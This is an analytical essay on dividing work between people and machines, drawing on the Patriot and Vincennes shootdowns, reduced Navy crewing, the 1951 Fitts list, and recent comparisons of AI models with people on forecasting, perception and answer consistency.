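During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. An American fighter bombed the radar of another Patriot that had wrongly tracked it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* gives these figures, citing a summary of a report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which nonetheless called the system's performance a "substantial success".

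The US and British governments explained the loss of the Tornado differently. The Patriot battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. US Central Command, in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the mistake to a failure of the aircraft's identification transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the transponder was one of several factors. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*, the British board also cited the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules for firing at them, crew training and the battery's autonomous operation.

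These factors support different claims, and each claim implies a different remedy:

| Claim | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The allocation was wrong | Operators take a larger part in choosing targets |
| Identification failed | Reliable transponders, and narrower criteria for calling something a missile |
| Training failed | Operators learn when to doubt the computer's classification |
| The battery was isolated | Links to headquarters and to other sensors |

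According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board thought that Patriot had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. But it also criticised the identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar with other battlefield sensors.

In the British list, "autonomy" means that a battery was working on its own, not that the computer fired by itself. FlightGlobal (2004) connects this with the state of the battery's communications suite. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that advised crews to operate Patriot manually and to avoid "autonomous fire units". Manual operation leaves more of the decision to the crew, and a link to headquarters gives them more information for making it.

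In the Tornado shootdown, the larger problem seems to have been the Patriot crew's information. According to Central Command, the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, so people were already involved in the decision. Their screen showed an incoming missile, and they received no transponder reply to contradict it. Cummings wrote that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. However, The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction, although that includes the missile's flight time. More time would have helped the crew only if they had other information to check.

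### Hawley's supervisors and Cummings's moral buffer

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had been writing about people and automated air defence since at least 1994, when the Army published his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*. After the shootdowns, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applied the theory of supervisory control to air-defence crews. It covered the Fitts list, Jordan's objection to it and Sheridan's levels, and described a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control to the computer.

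Hawley and colleagues did not want to take the computer out of the job. Missiles approach too fast for that, and Patriot's successes against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars came in automatic mode with an operator watching. They argued that a crew that supervises a computer needs more skill than one that works the controls, because it has to judge when the computer is wrong. They drew on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour:

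- **Skill-based:** practised actions that need little conscious control, such as typing a command.
- **Rule-based:** following a known rule for a familiar situation.
- **Knowledge-based:** working out what to do when no rule fits.

Automation takes over much of the skill-based and rule-based work and leaves people with the knowledge-based work. But the Army was training Patriot crews mainly in facts about air defence and which buttons to press, with little attention to deciding what to do in a particular situation. The boards of inquiry into the shootdowns had criticised training that would "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues recommended realistic scenarios, careful reviews afterwards and enough time to build expertise.

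This explains how a crew could accept a false classification without much thought, and it connects allocation with training instead of treating them as competing explanations. A designer who gives the computer the routine work also creates a need for a different kind of training. But the 2005 report mostly applies findings from other fields, such as factory automation and nuclear power. It includes no measurements of what Patriot crews knew or how alert they were, and its theory could have explained the opposite error almost as well, in which a crew wrongly overruled the computer and let a real missile through. The preface to Hawley (2017), a later account for a Washington think tank, calls the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

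Cummings used the same shootdowns, along with the Vincennes, to introduce an argument about responsibility. She proposed that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. Part of her evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, in which people were much more likely to refuse to give someone electric shocks when they could see that person. She also argued that operators may treat the decision as the computer's. In one experiment she cites, people who had to justify their performance in a flight simulator were less likely to follow the automation into error.

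The shootdowns are poor evidence for the moral buffer argument, though it may well apply to her main military example, an officer who plans a missile strike from a thousand miles away. The operators who shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was coming at them, and the captain of the Vincennes believed that his ship was in danger. Fear for one's own life is close to the opposite of emotional distance. Showing that a moral buffer was at work would require evidence that the operators felt less responsible because a computer was involved, and that they would otherwise have held their fire.

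Cummings also suggested that systems should involve as few people as possible in each decision, since people in groups tend to feel less responsible. On the Vincennes, several people accepted one operator's reports without checking them, but one crew member stood up and told the captain that the aircraft might be an airliner. With a smaller team, fewer people could have repeated the mistake or questioned it.

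### Fewer sailors

The Navy cut crews mainly to save money. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Optimized Ship Crewing* (2003) that the crew is the largest single expense over a ship's life. The Navy wanted its new destroyer, which became the Zumwalt class (DDG-1000), to sail with 125 to 175 people, compared with about 300 on the existing Arleigh Burke class.

Allocation analysis connected the financial goal to the design. Analysts list the ship's functions and ask whether a machine could perform each one, whether people ashore could do it, or whether the ship could do without it. They then add up the work that remains:

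crew = hours of work per week ÷ hours each sailor can work per week

In a hypothetical example, a ship that needs 21,000 hours of work a week needs 300 sailors if each can work 70 hours. If automation and help from shore halve the crew's work, the ship needs 150.

This reverses the usual order of design, in which designers allocate functions by the comparison rule and the number of people follows from the allocation. Here the Navy set the number early, and designers looked for an allocation that would produce it. The subtitle of Kennedy's thesis, *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation of System Functions*, explicitly describes the model as "a way to achieve manning goals in new systems". Having a target is not wrong, but it gives analysts a reason to be optimistic about what machines can do.

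Slightly overestimating the work saved has a large effect on the crew's workload. If the changes in the example remove only 40 per cent of the work, 12,600 hours a week remain, enough for 180 sailors, so a crew of 150 would have to work 84 hours each. For the real destroyer, GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* found in 2020 that the Navy had relied on unproven assumptions without testing how much its estimates depended on them, so its forecasts of operating and support costs were too optimistic.

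The Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, was a more direct test of minimal crewing. The Navy planned a core crew of 40, not counting the specialists who ran the equipment for a particular mission or flew the helicopter. It raised the number to 50 for the first long deployment, when USS Freedom went to Singapore in 2013 to "prove its concept" (GAO, *Littoral Combat Ship*, 2014). GAO concluded that the deployment had revealed risks in the ship's operating concepts and left its costs uncertain. Navy reviews had already found "insufficient manning of ships leading to crew fatigue", according to gCaptain's *Unreleased GAO Report Deals Latest Blow to Troubled LCS Program*. The Navy later changed to a single crew of about 70, including the mission specialists.

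This is better evidence than the shootdowns in one respect, because the Navy made a numerical forecast before the ship sailed that experience could contradict. Still, the sailors' fatigue shows only that the crew had more work than it could comfortably do. The planners may have expected too much of the automation, underestimated the maintenance or relied too heavily on help from shore, and only the first would be a mistake about what machines can do. The ships also had problems that crew size alone could not explain. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) reported that the fleet had not demonstrated the capabilities it needed for its mission.

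### What an accident can prove

Investigators study a shootdown because something went wrong, and they rarely examine an uneventful watch with the same care. If they found stressed crews in nine out of ten mistaken shootdowns, but nine out of ten correct engagements also involved stressed crews, stress would not distinguish the mistakes from the correct decisions. The Fogarty inquiry reports that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one Gulf control centre in a single week, so American ships were clearly not firing at most of the aircraft they saw. But it gives no count of airliners that flew towards a warship during a gun battle, which is the figure needed for a useful comparison.

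Patriot's record also doesn't show whether another allocation would have been better, however the error rate is calculated. Of the 11 objects that its batteries apparently shot down, two (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. If friendly aircraft came within range a hypothetical 20,000 times, the rate was one in 10,000. Manual crews might have spared both aircraft but missed three of the nine ballistic missiles, and the comparison would then depend on where those three landed.

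Learning from one failure can also contribute to the next. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. The Navy then revised its rules to make clear that a captain did not have to wait to be fired on. Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for the decision to fire on Flight 655. Someone arguing from the Stark alone would want quicker engagement, perhaps by a machine, which is the opposite of what the Vincennes alone would suggest.

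Hindsight affects the evidence. A controller on the Vincennes remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the inquiry traced to the airliner's fall, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Without the recordings, his honest memory would have supported the crew's account. Details also change as people retell a case. Cummings describes the airliner as climbing away from the ship, but it was coming closer as it climbed. This error makes the crew's mistake sound stranger than it was.

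Even so, a single case can disprove a general claim. The Vincennes case counts against the belief that a trained crew will notice correct information on its own consoles, and the Tornado case counts against the belief that human involvement prevents a mistaken launch. Designers make such assumptions when they add an approval step and count it as a safeguard.

Cases can also show that a predicted failure happens. Government Executive's report quotes the Army briefing as saying that Patriot had positively identified too few aircraft in past exercises. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational testing, said that joint tests had found problems in telling friend from foe as early as the beginning of the 1990s. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as writing that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise". A warning recorded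 before the event is much stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. However, these warnings predicted poor identification, so they only indirectly support the theory that operators rely too much on computers. They confirm that the computer would sometimes give operators false information to rely on.

### How recent writers use the cases

Current work on artificial intelligence cites the Patriot shootdowns mainly as examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a recent paper, calls the costs of this bias in the military "among the most salient and tragic" and cites Cummings for the Patriot case, adding that the operators had complied with the system. But compliance alone does not establish bias. A crew that sees a missile symbol, gets no reply identifying the aircraft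 as friendly and follows its rules of engagement may be trusting the computer as much as it was trained to.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, looks for the explanation in the organisation rather than the operator. It contrasts the Army's approach to automation with the Navy's and presents Patriot as a case of "a bias towards the system". That fits the boards' criticism of training rather well. The Vincennes complicates the contrast because its crew erred by trusting one another's reports over the system's data.

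Recent writing cites the small-crew ships as evidence about shipbuilding instead. In March 2025 GAO compared the Navy's delayed frigate programme with its earlier performance on the Littoral Combat Ship and the Zumwalt class, as examples of practices that raise costs, delay delivery and produce ships that do not perform as expected. Anyone using these ships as evidence against reduced crews now has to separate the effect of having too few sailors from the effects of other problems in building them.

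## The eleven statements compared with present machines

De Winter and Dodou, who treat the Fitts list as a theory of what people automate, think it has lasted because it is a good one. They judge it by six criteria that psychologists had used to assess models of the mind:

| Criterion | De Winter and Dodou's case for the list |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | It captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better |
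| Explanatory adequacy | The statements are consistent with one another and rest on what psychologists knew about human limits |
| Interpretability | Readers can easily understand it |
| Simplicity | It has no equations and no links between functions |
| Descriptive adequacy | It matches what designers have automated in aviation, robotics and cars |
| Generalisability | It covers physical and mental work and, more arguably, still holds decades later |

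The list clearly does well on simplicity and interpretability. A simple theory can still be false, so the case for the list depends mostly on the last two criteria, which are also the weakest.

Testing descriptive adequacy requires evidence about whether people or machines perform a function better, beyond the fact that one of them already does it. De Winter and Dodou point out that machines usually collect the data and run the automatic controls, while people diagnose, plan and decide. But if we conclude that computers are better at holding an aircraft's heading because they already do it, the theory cannot fail the test. De Winter and Dodou also count cost as part of performance, along with precision, power and speed, so a company that replaces a careful inspector with a cheaper, less precise machine confirms the theory too. Sheridan's principle of automating what is predictable fits the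 observed division of work about equally well.

In discussing whether the Fitts list holds over time, De Winter and Dodou concede that computers had already overtaken people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips. But they argue that people in highly automated systems still look after the bigger picture. The rule that designers automate what machines do better is separate from the eleven statements about what that is, and it could hold for centuries even if every statement were reversed.

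### Opinion in 2015

To find out whether people still agreed with the statements, de Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering students whether people surpass machines or machines surpass people on each one. The students used an electronic voting system, and 2,948 people from 103 countries answered the same questions online. Respondents put machines ahead on detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities that Fitts and colleagues had given to people. De Winter and Hancock add that Fitts and colleagues had anticipated some of these disagreements, noting for instance that machines can sense energy outside the range of the eye and ear.

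A poll measures belief, and the question can be read in several ways. Someone asked about detecting faint light might think of a space telescope or a phone camera, and could reasonably answer differently for each. Tests from 2026 suggest that the respondents overestimated how well the machines of their day could perceive.

### Induction and judgment

Machines' recent success in mathematics might seem to refute the claim that people are better at inductive reasoning. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions this result alongside computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow.

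These results are better evidence about deduction, which the list already assigned to machines, than about induction. Each line of a finished proof follows from earlier ones, so a computer can check it. Finding the proof also involves guessing which intermediate results are true and worth proving, which is closer to what the 1951 report meant by induction. But a machine that tries a great many possible proofs and checks each one could conceivably succeed without forming any general principle.

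Ordinary machine learning counts more directly against the statement. A program that learns from examples to recognise junk mail forms a general principle from many observations, though it stores the principle as a large set of numbers. So machines can now reason inductively, at least in this sense. It is harder to tell whether people still reason inductively better than machines. Kelly and colleagues planned to test this kind of reasoning, but none of their questions on it passed the quality checks.

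Judgment is easier to compare, because forecasting contests score people and machines on the same questions. The forecasting website Metaculus asks, for example, how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, against a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero would be a draw, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

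| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on different questions against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

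People still have some advantages in Wilson's results. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. The draw therefore applies only to the best bots, and the professionals are hardly typical people. The 1951 statement does not specify which people or machines it compares, and the answer now depends on both.

Forecasting is also only one kind of judgment. A forecaster receives a precise question, but a controller in an unprecedented emergency, the 1951 report's example, first has to work out what the question is.

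### Perception and flexibility

AI models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 such questions, some with pictures, and put them to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One question was how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Most often the models misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, but a second model repeated the sorting and put the share at 72 per cent.

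Longer reasoning did little to improve the models' answers to vision questions. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistently correct answers fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision questions.

The researchers also had four people attempt each original question without calculators or other tools. People were most accurate on vision, at 84 per cent, and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions, at 76 per cent. The models averaged 83 per cent on vision and 98 per cent on the mathematical questions. The human figures include questions that the researchers later dropped, so only the order of the categories can be compared, not the scores. That order is much the same as in 1951, when Fitts and colleagues assigned perception to people and deduction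 to machines.

The list's claim that people surpass machines at perception is now doubtful for the best models. Across all the original questions in the final test, a single person was right 91 per cent of the time, while the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on those questions and close variants of them. The selection of questions even favoured people, since the researchers kept only those that at least three of the four people had solved and that some earlier model had got wrong. The list holds up fairly well as an account of what people and machines are each relatively good at.

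The evidence on flexibility is mixed. A chatbot can now reword a paragraph in dozens of ways, which was the 1951 report's example of human flexibility. Yet in 8 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, the model gave the answer to the original version of a well-known puzzle that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. People make similar mistakes. Three of the four people asked about an event that had never happened named a real treaty.

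Machines are probably now better than people at detection, since instruments can register single photons. The comparison is less clear for long-term storage than the 2015 poll suggests. Machines can store far more than people, but Fitts and colleagues also meant recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, which storage capacity does not measure.

### Machines that are not uniform

Most of the statements in favour of machines still look sound. Computers deduce and calculate better than people, they can erase a stored number completely, and a company can run thousands of copies of a program at once.

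*Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) tested the statement about smooth and precise force. In the study, 26 people worked with a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a surface by positioning a tool and pressing it down. Based on the list, the researchers expected that the person should position the tool and the robot should press it. This arrangement caused significantly less grinding of undamaged areas than the reverse, and participants found it less frustrating. The result supports the list on force but is weaker evidence on perception, because when the robot positioned the tool, it followed a planned path and did not have to find the damage by sight.

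The 1951 claim that machines do repetitive, routine work more uniformly than people is still true of a pocket calculator. A language model, however, usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently models answer a question and close variants of it. They grouped the questions into families of four, each with an original and three variants that had, for example, different names or a different layout. They ran every question six times on each model and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra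 on a single try but 29 points behind on getting all 16 right.

Some drop is unavoidable, because one error in 16 is enough to fail a family. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 answers right in

0.97¹⁶ = 0.61

or 61 per cent of families. The leading models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run. The other half came from questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others.

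A model that makes the same mistake on every run is at least uniform on that question. But when one of the better models failed in a family of four questions, it usually got only one wrong and answered the other three correctly on every run. Someone who had tested it on those three would have had good reason to trust it with the fourth.

The claim that machines respond uniformly therefore fails for these models. Whether they are more uniform than people remains open, because nobody gave the human participants the same question twice. The five best models were right on all four tries for 94 to 98 per cent of questions. For 63 per cent of the original questions, all four people were right, but that figure does not show how consistently one person would answer over four tries. Language models may still surpass people at routine work, but a designer can no longer assume that a machine that has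 done a job correctly once will do it correctly again.

### Cummings's scale of uncertainty

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, proposed allocating functions by the kind of reasoning they need and the uncertainty involved. She added a fourth kind of behaviour, expertise, to Rasmussen's three, which Hawley had applied to Patriot crews. By her definition, a pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown as many hours without any.

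| Behaviour | Example | Cummings's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and speed | The best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule-based | Following the procedure for an engine warning light | A possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge-based | Deciding to land a crippled airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 | A computer can help to organise and filter the data |
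| Expertise | Assessing an unfamiliar situation quickly from long experience | People reason better, but a computer can assist as a teammate |

Uncertainty generally increases down the table, which strengthens the case for human involvement. Uncertainty can come from the surroundings, as when birds fly into an engine, or from the people and machines themselves. The levels blend into one another, and a single event can involve several. In the Hudson landing, the captain chose to land on the river, and the aircraft's computer calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the controls accordingly.

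Cummings's scheme does better than the list on perception and consistency. She wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human sight, and that this would hold back automation of seemingly simple tasks, such as getting a driverless car to obey a police officer's gestures. Twelve years later, leading models still fail most often at vision. She also counted algorithms that act partly at random as a source of uncertainty, so under her scheme a person has reason to supervise a language model that gives different answers to the same question.

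Cummings's scheme does worse on reasoning. She wrote that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially true expertise, were "for now" beyond computers, and that progress was slow. Proving the Riemann hypothesis surely takes expertise. A defender could answer that mathematics involves little uncertainty, because the axioms are fixed and a computer can check the result. Cummings said something similar about chess. But if low uncertainty explains the result, the type of reasoning adds little to the explanation. Forecasting is harder to explain this way, because the questions are inherently uncertain and the best bots now roughly match professionals.

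The scheme is now more useful as a set of questions than as a forecast, because engineers can ask the questions again about each new machine. Cummings wanted them to ask, for instance, whether their sensors could supply all the necessary data reliably enough to match a trained person.

The 1951 list has only a general caveat, that it applied to "present-day machines". That phrase now covers calculators, robot arms and language models, which have few strengths in common, so most of the eleven statements are true of some machines and false of others. A list could be accurate if it named the machine and the conditions. Even with such a list, the designer of the coastal radar station would still have to find out how well the operator identifies aircraft once a computer takes over the tracking.
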